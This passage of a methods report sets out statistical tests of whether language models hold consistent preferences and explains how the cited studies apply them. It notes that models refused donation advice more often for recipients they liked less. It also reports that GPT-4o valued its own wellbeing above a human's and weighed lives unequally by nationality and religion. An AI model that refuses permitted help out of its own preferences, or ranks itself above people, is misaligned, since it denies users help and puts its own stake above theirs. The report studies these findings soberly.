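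Another test gave the model a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. The chance of winning $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and the test checked whether the model switched to the gamble only once. The prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so it could pass by calculating expected values. Passing shows that a model can pursue a stated goal consistently, but it is weaker evidence about the model's own preferences.

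### What a ranking means when choices are probabilistic

Transitivity needs a probabilistic definition if a model sometimes chooses *x* over *y* and sometimes *y* over *x*. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested three:

- The *weak utility model* requires a single ranking in which the higher option wins at least half the time in every pair.
- The *high-certainty model* requires it to win at least 90% of the time.
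- The *mixture model* (they call it the general random utility model) allows the system to follow a different ranking for each answer, drawn at random. With three options, this requires P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1, whichever way the auditor names the options.

Neither the weak utility model nor the mixture model implies the other. If *x* always beats *y*, *y* always beats *z*, and *x* beats *z* half the time, the probabilities fit the weak utility model but not the mixture model, because 1 + 1 − 0.5 exceeds 1. If a system instead follows the ranking *xyz* 40% of the time, and *yzx*, *zxy* and *zyx* 20% of the time each, then *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z* 60% of the time each, but *x* beats *z* only 40% of the time. These probabilities fit the mixture model but not the weak utility model, because the majorities form a cycle even though every ranking the system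 uses is transitive.

An auditor who wants to give each outcome one number should test the weak utility model. Double cancellation can be restated in terms of choice frequencies in the same way. If each premise holds at least half the time, the conclusion must too.

Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short scenarios and asked which was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. The scenarios came in six sets, grouped by severity, and each pair appeared in both orders, which produced 60 choice sets of 21 pairs each. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers from each model's first token, so the results contain no sampling noise.

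The weak utility model fitted 36 of the 60 choice sets, the mixture model 13 and the high-certainty model 8. GPT-5.2 had the best results, with the weak utility model fitting 10 of its 12 sets and the high-certainty model fitting six. These figures are far better than chance, since only 0.24% of possible patterns of pairwise winners among seven options are transitive. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the triples that violated it, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

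The 60% pass rate for the weak utility model can't be compared directly with the much higher transitivity scores for portfolios, because the two measure different things. A set of seven options contains 35 triples, and a single cycle fails the whole set. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 1.5% per triple would cause about 41% of sets to fail. Wasson and colleagues also tested each order separately, so position bias could contribute to the failures, whereas the portfolio study averaged it out first.

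Averaging too much can produce a fit or a ranking that appears in none of the separate sets. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each AI model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five AI models fitted both the weak utility model and the mixture model. Their rankings were also nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But Gemini fitted the mixture model only after averaging, since none of its 12 sets did. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok each had an average ranking that matched none of the rankings from its separate sets.

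Averaging across wordings can also create a violation. An example from Wasson and colleagues applies equally to double cancellation. Suppose the two premises and the conclusion hold with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one wording, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Neither wording violates the condition, because the conclusion holds in the first and a premise fails in the second. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which violate it because both premises are above 0.5 and the conclusion is below. The auditor should therefore average the two orders of the same question but test each wording separately.

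### A stable order with unstable strengths

Most models in the portfolio study scored close to 1 on transitivity and much lower on irrelevant alternatives. The scores can differ because transitivity depends only on which option wins, while the second score depends on how often it wins. Suppose the assistant favours the five-day plan over the two-day plan by 3 to 1, and the odds become 9 to 1 when the auditor adds a plan that is worse than both. The assistant still favours the five-day plan, but the gap in log odds has doubled from 1.10 to 2.20.

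An additive fit uses the gaps in value inferred from choice frequencies. If value is additive, raising coverage from 60% to 80% must add the same amount at every delay. Suppose the auditor measures this increase in value as 1.10 at five days, using pairs of plans, and as 2.20 at two days, using menus with a third plan. A regression would show an interaction between coverage and delay that comes entirely from the difference in menu format. Using the same format throughout avoids this error, but the fitted gaps still apply only to that format.

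Tests that use only the order of preferences are safer, because a change in the strength of a preference does not affect them unless it reverses a choice. Reversals are most likely when options are nearly equal. Violations of double cancellation often involve such close trade-offs, so the auditor should check that each of the three choices stays the same when the options are reordered and the question is reworded.

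The score for irrelevant alternatives is also flawed as a comparison between models because it measures changes in logits, so the same proportional change lowers the score more in a model with larger logit gaps. Gemma 4 had the largest gaps for a given difference in utility and the lowest score, while Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest gaps and the highest score. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but different logit scales. Quadrupling the scale lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.50. The larger scale alone would have lowered it only to about 0.8, so the added option also had a larger proportional effect.

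The study suggests that position bias and sensitivity to irrelevant alternatives have a common source, because their scores "covary strongly". The figures in the table do not support this. The correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24 across the 12 models, and Gemini scored 0 for identical options but 0.80 for irrelevant alternatives.

### Comparing models that obey and violate a condition

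When an auditor has only sampled answers, each observed frequency is an estimate of the true probability *p*. With *n* independent answers, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, this is 0.11, so the estimate could fall below one half.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, show how to handle this uncertainty. They asked ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between pairs of gambles from five sets used in earlier experiments on people. Each set had five gambles, in which a higher chance of winning came with a smaller prize. They presented each pair in six wordings and both orders, with ten random seeds, which gave 60,000 choices in total. They pooled the two orders, so each pair had 20 answers from each model in each wording.

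For each combination of model, gamble set and wording, Song and colleagues calculated a *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under a statistical model that requires transitivity divided by their probability under one that allows any choice probabilities. If all combinations of choice probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor equals the share of the posterior distribution that satisfies transitivity divided by the share of the prior that does. They counted values below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity and values above 3.16 as substantial evidence for it.

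Only 11 of 600 tests showed a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of the weak utility model. All 11 were in model versions tuned for chat or instructions, and seven were in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred with the one wording that combined percentages with dollar signs.

The low failure rate is weaker evidence for stable preferences than it appears. A model that always chose whichever gamble came first would give each gamble ten wins out of 20 after pooling. The Bayes factor for the weak utility model would then be exactly 1, which is inconclusive. The mixture model would get strong support, because equal probabilities lie well inside the region it allows. Song and colleagues found that the mixture model consistently fitted the untuned base models best, as we would also expect if those models mostly ignored the gambles. The auditor should therefore report both the number of violations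 and the number of pairs with a clear winner.

The same method works for double cancellation. In the nine-plan example, let the three probabilities be

- *p*₁ for choosing 80% in ten days over 60% in five;
- *p*₂ for choosing 95% in five days over 80% in two;
- *p*₃ for choosing 95% in ten days over 60% in two.

The condition fails if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are above one half and *p*₃ is below it, or if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are below one half and *p*₃ is above it. These are two of the eight possible combinations, so one quarter of the prior violates the condition.

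Suppose the auditor collects 20 answers per pair, and the plans named first win 14, 14 and 6 times. Each probability then has a 96% chance of being on the same side of 0.5 as its observed frequency. The chance of a violation is 0.96³, or about 0.89, so the chance that the condition holds is 0.11. The Bayes factor for the condition is 0.11/0.75 = 0.15, which is substantial evidence against it. With 12, 12 and 8 wins, the frequencies still violate the condition, but the Bayes factor is 0.62, so the result is inconclusive.

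Even data that fit the condition perfectly could raise the Bayes factor in its favour only to 1/0.75 = 1.33. A single double-cancellation test can therefore provide substantial evidence against an additive form but never substantial evidence for it, which is another reason to test a larger grid.

### Correcting for many tests

More tests also mean more false alarms. Suppose the auditor runs one double-cancellation test on each of the 100 3-by-3 grids inside a 5-by-5 grid. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor could see five violations in a system whose values are additive. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, here 0.05/100 = 0.0005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even though the tests share many choices.

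Song and colleagues did not correct for running 600 tests, and a Bayes factor threshold does not hold the false-alarm rate at a chosen level. Some of their 11 violations could therefore be due to chance, although finding so many in one model and one wording suggests a systematic cause.

The auditor also has to use one set of answers to choose which conditions to test and collect new answers for the test itself. If a first round of 20 answers per pair suggests several violations, the most striking ones will partly be due to luck.

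### How many answers one test needs

The number of answers needed depends mainly on how decisive the choices are. Suppose the assistant violates double cancellation, with *p*₁ and *p*₂ equal to *p* and *p*₃ equal to 1 − *p*. The auditor reports a violation only if all three frequencies differ from one half in the direction a violation requires, each at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Because all three tests must pass, the chance of falsely reporting a violation is also at most 5%.

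The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the violation. Each of the three comparisons then needs a 92.8% chance of success, since 0.928³ = 0.8. The approximate number of answers per pair is

*n* = [ (½*z*₁ + *z*₂√(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − ½) ]².

Here *z*₁ is 1.645, for the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 1.463, for the 92.8% chance of success. At *p* = 0.6, this gives [(0.822 + 0.717)/0.1]² = 237. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed, because wins come in whole numbers. The table uses the binomial distribution to correct for this and rounds up so that the auditor can ask equally often in both orders.

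| Probability of the more frequent choice | One test: answers per pair | One test: total | Each of 100 corrected tests: answers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 250 | about 750 | about 570 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 42 | 28 |

Many studies collect 20 answers per pair. With that many, the auditor would detect the violation 97% of the time when the choices are decisive (probabilities of 0.9), but only 0.2% of the time when they are close (probabilities of 0.6). A finding of no violations therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how decisive the choices were.

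These numbers hold only if the answers are independent. Repeating a question at temperature zero usually produces the same answer, so 250 repetitions would give little more information than one.

Repeating one prompt, even thousands of times, also cannot show whether the violation would appear with another wording. Testing that requires a random sample of wordings. If only half of all suitable wordings produced the violation, five chosen at random would all show it with probability 1/32, or about 3%. Five violations in five wordings would therefore be good evidence that most wordings produce it.

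## Test results for additive, price-based and exchange-rate forms in language models

Three studies of language models each use a specific form for value. The first tests a sum of moral ratings, and the second tests an item's value minus its price. The third uses a logarithm of the number of lives saved to calculate exchange rates, after checking how well this form fits.

### A person's acts as a sum

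Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, used a benchmark called Moral Composition Arena to ask ten language models which of two people is morally better. The first stage describes each person by a single act, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich. There are 229 acts in five categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The second stage describes each person by a *profile* of two acts from different categories.

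The profiles use only 20 of the acts, one for each category at each of four intensities: extreme wrong (−2), minor wrong (−1), minor virtue (+1) and extreme virtue (+2). Pairing acts from different categories in every possible way gives 160 profiles. A language model assigned the intensities, and the median of three human ratings matched the model's rating for 90% of the full set of acts.

Zhang and colleagues turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Every act and every profile starts at 1000, and each comparison moves up to 32 points from the loser to the winner, with less expected wins moving more points. The expected win rate follows the Bradley–Terry formula, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The ten models made 29,134 choices in total.

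If a model adds up a person's acts, the sum of the two act ratings should predict the profile's rating. On average, it explained 73% of the variance in profile ratings, ranging from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash. This is weak evidence of addition, because almost any rule under which better acts make a better person would also give a good fit. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared groups of profiles with nearly equal sums:

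| Profile | Average sum of act ratings | Average profile rating |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme virtue and minor wrong | 2119.0 | 1098.4 |
| Two minor virtues | 2120.1 | 1063.4 |

The first group's rating is 35.0 points higher (95% interval 24.5 to 43.0), and the difference, which Zhang and colleagues call the *extremity premium*, is positive in all ten models. Under the Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. The models' actual preference may be stronger, because each profile took part in only 15 comparisons, which limits how far the ratings can spread. Two minor wrongs also outranked an extreme wrong with a minor virtue, although the sums in this contrast matched less closely.

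People were less united than the models. In five contrasts between an extreme virtue paired with a minor wrong and two minor virtues, 25 participants agreed with the models in 62% of their choices (95% interval 49 to 76%), so they may have been evenly split.

### The simulated additive judge

The rating procedure could distort the results even if a model added the values of acts perfectly. To measure this distortion, Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge for each model. The judge took the model's act ratings as the true values, added them for each profile, and always chose the profile with the higher total. They then reran both stages with the simulated choices, using ten new schedules of comparisons per model.

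A perfect procedure would give a slope of 1 when profile ratings are regressed on the sums. The simulated judges had an average slope of 0.973, and the real models had 0.862. Adding back the simulated judges' shortfall of 0.027 gives the real models a corrected slope of 0.889. Their profile ratings are therefore less spread out than the sums, and the procedure explains only about a fifth of the gap between their original slope and 1. Noise may explain part of the rest, because the real models make some random choices, unlike the simulated judges, and random errors in the act ratings flatten the slope.

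A slope below 1 is not evidence against an additive form, because multiplying every act's value by 0.889 does not change the order of the profiles.

The calibration does not cover the extremity premium, which is the result relevant to additivity. Zhang and colleagues report the simulated judges' slopes but not their premiums. Those premiums would show how large a premium the procedure can create even when judgments are additive.

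### An additive function that fits both contrasts

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' rule is not additive. Their contrasts are evidence against a rule that adds up the separately measured act ratings, but an additive function with different values can reproduce both contrasts. The counterexample below, which is not from their paper, gives the four intensities values of −10, −1, 1 and 5. The last column shows evenly graded values for comparison.

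| Profile | Sum with −10, −1, 1, 5 | Sum with −2, −1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme virtue and minor wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Two minor virtues | 2 | 2 |
| Two minor wrongs | −2 | −2 |
| Extreme wrong and minor virtue | −9 | −1 |

Like the models, a judge with the first set of values prefers the extreme virtue with a minor wrong to two minor virtues, and two minor wrongs to the extreme wrong with a minor virtue. A judge with the second set has the opposite preference in both cases. But if both judges always choose the option with the higher value, we can't tell them apart from their answers about single acts, because both sets put the four intensities in the same order.

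Real models' answers are not perfectly consistent, so their ratings contain some information about how far apart acts are. The ratings contain the least information about extreme acts, which win or lose nearly every comparison.

The counterexample allows acts of the same intensity to differ in value. Each group of profiles uses every category equally often, so under any additive form a group's average depends only on the average value at each intensity. The two contrasts require the gap between minor and extreme acts, on both the good and the bad side, to be larger than the gap between a minor wrong and a minor virtue. That seems a reasonable way to value such acts.

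The paper's appendices report several checks on the premium, but none of them rules out this explanation:

- Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve leaves a premium of 35.4. The curve adjusts the total after the ratings have been added, so it cannot correct an extreme act's value before the addition.
- Comparing only profiles whose sums differ by at most 20 points gives 40.1, but the sums still come from the same act ratings.
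- Removing acts that won or lost every comparison raises the premium to 42.6. These acts are the ones whose ratings are most likely to understate how extreme they are, so they cannot be the whole explanation. An act that won 14 comparisons out of 15 could still be underrated.
- Regrouping the profiles by the human intensity labels gives 36.9.

The 95% intervals for all these figures reflect noise in the models' choices but not the selection of acts. A different set of 20 acts could give a different premium.

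A direct test of the additive form would estimate a free value for each of the 20 acts from the 160 profile ratings and measure how much variation remains. An additive form could easily fail this test because there are many more ratings than values to estimate, but the paper does not report such a fit. Profiles with a loyalty act scored about 10 points above the fitted line, and those with a care act scored about 9 points below it. An additive function with free values could explain this by giving the loyalty acts higher values and the care acts lower ones.

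### What the paper's own exchange rates imply

One appendix contains figures that do bear on additive forms in general. For any two categories, such as loyalty and care, the 16 profiles form a grid of four intensities by four. Zhang and colleagues fitted

rating = α + β_A × *i* + β_B × *j*

to each grid, where *i* and *j* are the intensities of the two acts. They call the ratio β_A/β_B a moral exchange rate. For example, one unit of loyalty has the same effect as 1.57 units of care.

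If value is additive on the rating scale, the slope for fairness depends only on the fairness acts, because every intensity of one category appears with every intensity of the other. The slope should be the same whether the other category is loyalty or sanctity, whatever values the individual acts have. The exchange rates should therefore multiply. One unit of fairness equals 0.73 units of loyalty, and one unit of loyalty equals 0.87 units of sanctity, so one unit of fairness should equal 0.73 × 0.87 = 0.64 units of sanctity. The fitted rate is 1.07. This is the largest discrepancy among the ten triples of categories. For care, loyalty and authority, the rates multiply as expected.

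This comparison, which is also not in the paper, is only weak evidence against additive forms. The exchange rates have no error margins, and each comes from 16 ratings. All ten models judged the same pairs of profiles in the same order, so averaging over models doesn't remove errors caused by the choice or order of pairs. A change of scale might also make the rates consistent.

The 1,200 comparisons per model cannot test independence directly, because the schedule excluded pairs of profiles that share an act. Double cancellation uses pairs without a shared act, so a new schedule could include all three choices for each test.

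The design also cannot distinguish adding from averaging, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When every profile has two acts, the average is half the sum, so both rank the profiles in the same order. They can rank profiles differently when the number of acts varies. If a heroic rescue is worth 5 and a small kindness 1, adding the kindness to a profile with only the rescue raises the total from 5 to 6 but lowers the average from 5 to 3.

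### An item's value minus its price

A second form treats an offer's utility as the item's value minus its price, *U*(*x*) − *p*. Castillo and Freer tested this form on students' choices between tasks and pay. In July 2026, Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested it on six language models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave each model a short description of what someone wants, for example a traveller whose main priority is a low fare, and asked about that person's preferences for flights, apartments or hotel rooms. The answers are therefore the model's estimates of someone else's values, but an auditor could use the same tests on a model's own preferences.

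Ford and colleagues asked two kinds of question. The first asks for the most the person would pay for an item. At that price, buying and not buying are equally good, so the answer should equal *U*(*x*). The second presents item *x* at price *p* and item *y* at price *q*, and asks what amount *r* to add to the second price to make the two offers equally good. Setting *U*(*y*) − (*q* + *r*) equal to *U*(*x*) − *p* gives

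*r* = [*U*(*y*) − *q*] − [*U*(*x*) − *p*].

Two tests follow from this formula.

- *The cross-format test.* Suppose a model answers that the traveller would pay at most $300 for a flight that costs $220, and at most $400 for one that costs $360. The flights are then worth $80 and $40 more than their prices, so *r* should be −$40. If the model answers −$10 when asked directly, the two formats disagree by $30, or about 10% of the average price.
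- *The path test.* The amount for going from one offer to another should equal the sum of the amounts for going through a third offer in between, because the third offer's utility cancels.

The form gives each item its own unconstrained value, so these tests don't show whether value is additive over features such as flight time or floor area. The form does assume that a dollar matters equally at every price and that an item's value doesn't depend on its listed price.

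### Separating inconsistency from noise

Ford and colleagues also fitted the item values that best reproduce a model's average answers. They measured the remaining disagreement as a root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the answers and the fit. Even a perfectly consistent model would have some error if its answers were noisy, so they used a *bootstrap*, a simulation based on the model's own answers:

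1. For each question, subtract the average from the model's 15 answers. What remains is that question's noise.
2. Draw 15 of these noise values at random, allowing repeats, and add them to the answer that the fitted values imply. This simulates a consistent model with the same noise.
3. Fit the item values again and calculate the new RMSE. The new fit is necessary because fitting absorbs part of the noise.
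4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and count how often the simulated RMSE is at least as large as the real one.

Each model answered nine groups of questions, one for each of three descriptions in each of three domains. After a Bonferroni correction, five models failed in all nine groups and Qwen 3.6 failed in four.

The table gives the average RMSE as a percentage of the average listed price, followed by the share of individual tests with a significant disagreement. The last column shows how often the two formats favoured opposite offers and both preferences were statistically clear.

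| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Path test failed | Cross-format test failed | Preference reversed between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
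| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen failed least often but had the largest error for hotels. Its answers were probably noisier, which makes inconsistencies harder to detect. For one of the apartment descriptions, noise alone would often produce an RMSE at least as large as Qwen's (*p* = 0.38). Qwen failed 6.2% of the path tests, close to the 5% expected by chance. Its low failure rate doesn't show that it is the most consistent model, because 15 answers per question were too few to tell.

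### Why hotels fit worst

For every model, the percentage error for hotels is at least four times as large as for flights or apartments. This is partly because the hotel fit can absorb less of the inconsistency in the answers. The hotel questions involve only three items, so the fit has three free values for 23 answers, whereas the flight and apartment fits have about one free value for every two answers. If the inconsistencies were random and equally large in all domains, this difference would make the hotel error only about a third larger.

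The hotel questions also test the price assumption more directly. Ford and colleagues offered rooms with 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars, each at $100, $550 and $1,000. The form requires a room to keep its value when its price rises from $100 to $1,000. The apartment set doesn't allow this comparison because each item has only one listed price. A model may treat price as information about quality, or assume that an extra $100 matters less at $1,000 than at $100. Either would violate the form's assumption, but the study cannot show whether that happened, because hotels also differ from the other domains in their price range.

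Large dollar errors did not usually reverse a preference. Across the six models, only one of the 19 reversals involved hotels, while 12 involved flights, where the errors were much smaller. An error can reverse a preference only if it is larger than the difference in value between the two offers, and that difference was often large for hotels. A program that only needs to pick the better of two very different hotels might therefore get the right answer from either format, but it could not rely on the dollar amounts.

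Ford and colleagues also divided four comparisons into smaller and smaller steps, for instance by changing an apartment's floor area a little at a time. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average disagreement with the direct answer rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with 16 steps. For Claude Opus 4.8, it rose from 6% to 17%. One possible cause is rounding. If each of 16 steps is worth $6 and a model rounds every answer up to $10, the answers add up to $160 instead of $96. The result is a reason to avoid long chains of small questions, but four comparisons are too few to establish a general law about how errors grow.

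These results are strong evidence that no single set of dollar values reproduces most of these models' answers. They do not show which format is closer to what the person wants. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues used a logarithmic form to calculate how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. They asked models to compare outcomes in which a certain number of people from a given country are saved from terminal illness. They first fitted a separate utility to every outcome, and then a curve for each country *X*:

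*U*_X(*N*) = *a*_X ln(*N*) + *b*_X.

Here *N* is the number of people, the slope *a* measures how strongly utility depends on *N*, and *b* is the utility of saving one person. Under this curve, every doubling of *N* adds the same utility, so going from one person to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They used the same kind of calculation to find that some models valued themselves above humans. GPT-4o, for example, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

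Fitting the utilities freely first makes it possible to test the logarithmic form, because the utilities could have followed another curve. Mazeika and colleagues describe many of the fits as very good, and they dropped any group whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05, so the reported exchange rates cover only groups that met this limit. At a mean squared error of 0.05, the curve typically misses by about 0.22 in utility. With a slope of 0.3, an error of that size in the gap between two curves would double or halve the exchange rate.

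### When an exchange rate stays constant

Saving *N* Americans is as good as saving *M* Japanese people if

*a*_US ln(*N*) + *b*_US = *a*_JP ln(*M*) + *b*_JP.

Solving for *N* and dividing by *M* gives the exchange rate:

*N*/*M* = exp((*b*_JP − *b*_US)/*a*_US) × *M*^(*a*_JP/*a*_US − 1).

The last factor is 1 for every *M* only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise the rate changes with the number of lives. The table shows how a rate of ten to one, measured at one Japanese life, changes when the slopes differ by 20%.

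| Japanese lives saved | Equal slopes | Japanese slope 20% lower | Japanese slope 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.0 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.6 | 63 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 100 |

With the lower slope, the bias disappears at 100,000 lives and reverses above that number. "Ten to one" therefore fully describes the bias only when the slopes are equal. Otherwise, an auditor also has to state the number of lives.

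Even with equal slopes, a large exchange rate can accompany a weak preference between countries. The rate is then exp(gap/slope), where the gap is *b*_JP − *b*_US, so a rate of ten requires a gap of 2.3 times the slope. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the noise in each outcome's utility has a standard deviation of 1. With a slope of 1, the gap is 2.3, and the model chooses the Japanese group 95% of the time. With a slope of 0.1, the gap is 0.23, and the model chooses the Japanese group 56% of the time. The rate is ten in both cases, but in the second it is high mainly because the model hardly responds to the number of people.

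The word "trade" also suggests giving up some lives in one group to save more in another within a single outcome. The comparisons do not cover this, since each outcome saves people from only one country. Suppose that the value of a mixed outcome is the sum of the two curves, and that their slopes *a* are equal. If 100 people from each country are already being saved, saving one more American adds about *a*/100, and so does saving one more Japanese person. The constants *b*, which produced the ten-to-one rate between single-country outcomes, do not affect these amounts, so the same fitted curves give a rate of one to one here. The one-to-one rate also depends on the assumption that the two values add, which nobody tested.

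### The dispute over framing

Critics of the study have argued that its prompt presents the options as observations about the world, not as a trade. A model could therefore read them as two pieces of news, and news that someone has been saved also implies that the person was ill. For example, news that a person in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is simply good, but the same news about a person in the United States may suggest an unusual outbreak. A model could prefer the first report for that reason, without valuing an American life less.

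The paper's first author replied that comparing such news was the intention. He added that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so learning that people in some country have it should not change a model's picture of the world. His reply answers the malaria example but not the objection that preferring one news item to another is different from being willing to sacrifice lives.

One critic tested the objection by rerunning the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with a prompt that stated what happened to both groups under each option. Where the original options were "600 Christians are saved" and "500 Muslims are saved", the new prompt added that 500 Muslims die in the first case and 600 Christians die in the second. Both models' preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker, though the exchange rates did not fall to exactly one to one.

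This finding may still be compatible with the robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues, who found high correlations between utilities when they changed the language, punctuation, question wording and option labels. Utilities can be highly correlated even when an exchange rate changes a lot. Suppose each of two countries has outcomes with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives saved, and the curves have equal slopes. If the rate is ten to one under one wording and one to one under another, the two sets of utilities still have a 0.91 correlation, because most of the variation comes from the number of lives, which affects both sets in the same way. To check whether an exchange rate is stable, an auditor has to calculate it separately for each wording.

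The first author also announced that a later version of the paper would report exchange rates much closer to one when the models reason before they answer. He accepted that the models do not have a single utility function, and suggested that immediate and reasoned answers may reflect different values. On that account, ten to one describes GPT-4o's immediate answers to one kind of prompt. It could be called the value that GPT-4o places on a life only if the rates were similar across prompts and with reasoning.

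The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and Llama 3.3. Zhang et al. and Ford et al. mostly used newer models, but they measured moral categories and dollar values, so their results do not show how those models weigh lives in different countries.

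## Whether the fitted function predicts behaviour elsewhere

Held-out accuracy measures how well a fitted function predicts more answers to the same kind of question, but an auditor usually wants to know about other behaviour. Suppose the release assistant reliably prefers the five-day plan to the ten-day plan, and the team tells it that a well-written proposal will get the five-day plan adopted. If the preference motivates the assistant, it should write a better proposal than it would for the ten-day plan.

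### Writing for a preferred outcome

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a test of this kind on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. It uses the fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of these models' held-out choices. The outcomes were either policy proposals or numbers of lives saved in a particular religion, animal species or country. Within each of these groups, utility almost always rose with the number of lives saved.

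The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on software failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. The models wrote each piece twice, once for an outcome from the top third of their own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. DeepSeek V3.2's ranking of animals, for example, runs from saving 60 humans at the top to saving one jellyfish at the bottom.

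Three other language models judged which text in each pair was better, seeing the texts in both orders but not the outcomes. The result was a tie for 54% of the 8,400 pairs, and the win rates exclude these ties. The researchers ran three more comparisons with the same tasks and judges.

| Text counted as winning | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
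| Written after a plea to do well | Written without the plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Written as a "world-class" writer | Written as a "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Written for a harmful cause | Written with no cause at stake | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome gave no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea to do well gave a reliable advantage in 25 of them, although both versions in that comparison had the same outcome at stake, funding for treatment at a children's hospital.

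### What the effort control rules out

The effort comparison rules out two explanations for a win rate near 50%, that the judges couldn't recognise better writing and that the models couldn't produce it. The plea also made the reports on software failures 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added only 1.6.

The comparison also makes a ceiling on quality an unlikely explanation. Texts written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time against the version without the plea, and adding the plea easily improved that version, so the models had room to do better.

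The incentives may still have been too small. There was no clear trend in win rate between pairs with small and large gaps in utility. Each extra unit of utility multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps did have the highest win rate, 57.3%, which is almost three standard errors above 50% if the pairs are independent. However, this is the highest of ten groups, and the rate did not rise steadily across the other nine. More extreme outcomes would be worth testing.

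The payoffs were also hypothetical, and the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. In *do llms have desires*, an online discussion of the study, a reader said it is hard to tell a model believably that lives depend on an essay. The reply was that stronger cues would reveal what the researchers wanted, and the models would respond to that.

The harmful causes were also fictional, but they made the writing worse. The researchers chose causes that training had probably taught the models to oppose, rather than selecting them from each model's fitted ranking. The writing may have become worse because the models ranked these outcomes very low, or because the descriptions triggered a trained reluctance to help. If the low rankings were responsible, preferences can affect effort, and the paper's conclusion that they do not act as incentives would be too broad. The policy results give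 some evidence against the low-ranking explanation. Most models ranked a national ban on abortion near the bottom, but larger utility gaps did not reliably predict better writing in that domain either.

The effort control is also limited, because a plea asks for good writing directly, while an incentive works only if the model connects good writing with getting the outcome. The researchers turned on reasoning for the essay task to give the models a chance to make this connection, and still found no effect.

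### Advice, refusals and effort

Preferences predict some other kinds of behaviour much better. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models from two unnamed providers. They used pairwise choices to measure each model's preferences among 72 potential donation recipients. They also had each model rank 36 of the recipients directly, and the result had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with the order from the pairwise choices. They then looked for the same preferences in separate conversations.

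| Behaviour | Relationship with preference |
|---|---|
| Recommending one of two recipients | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | More accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relationship in two |
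| Solving longer tasks with software tools | No significant difference in any model |

The high correlations for advice are less surprising given that "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar questions. A model could base both answers on the same judgement of how much good each recipient does, without its preference influencing its advice. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences.

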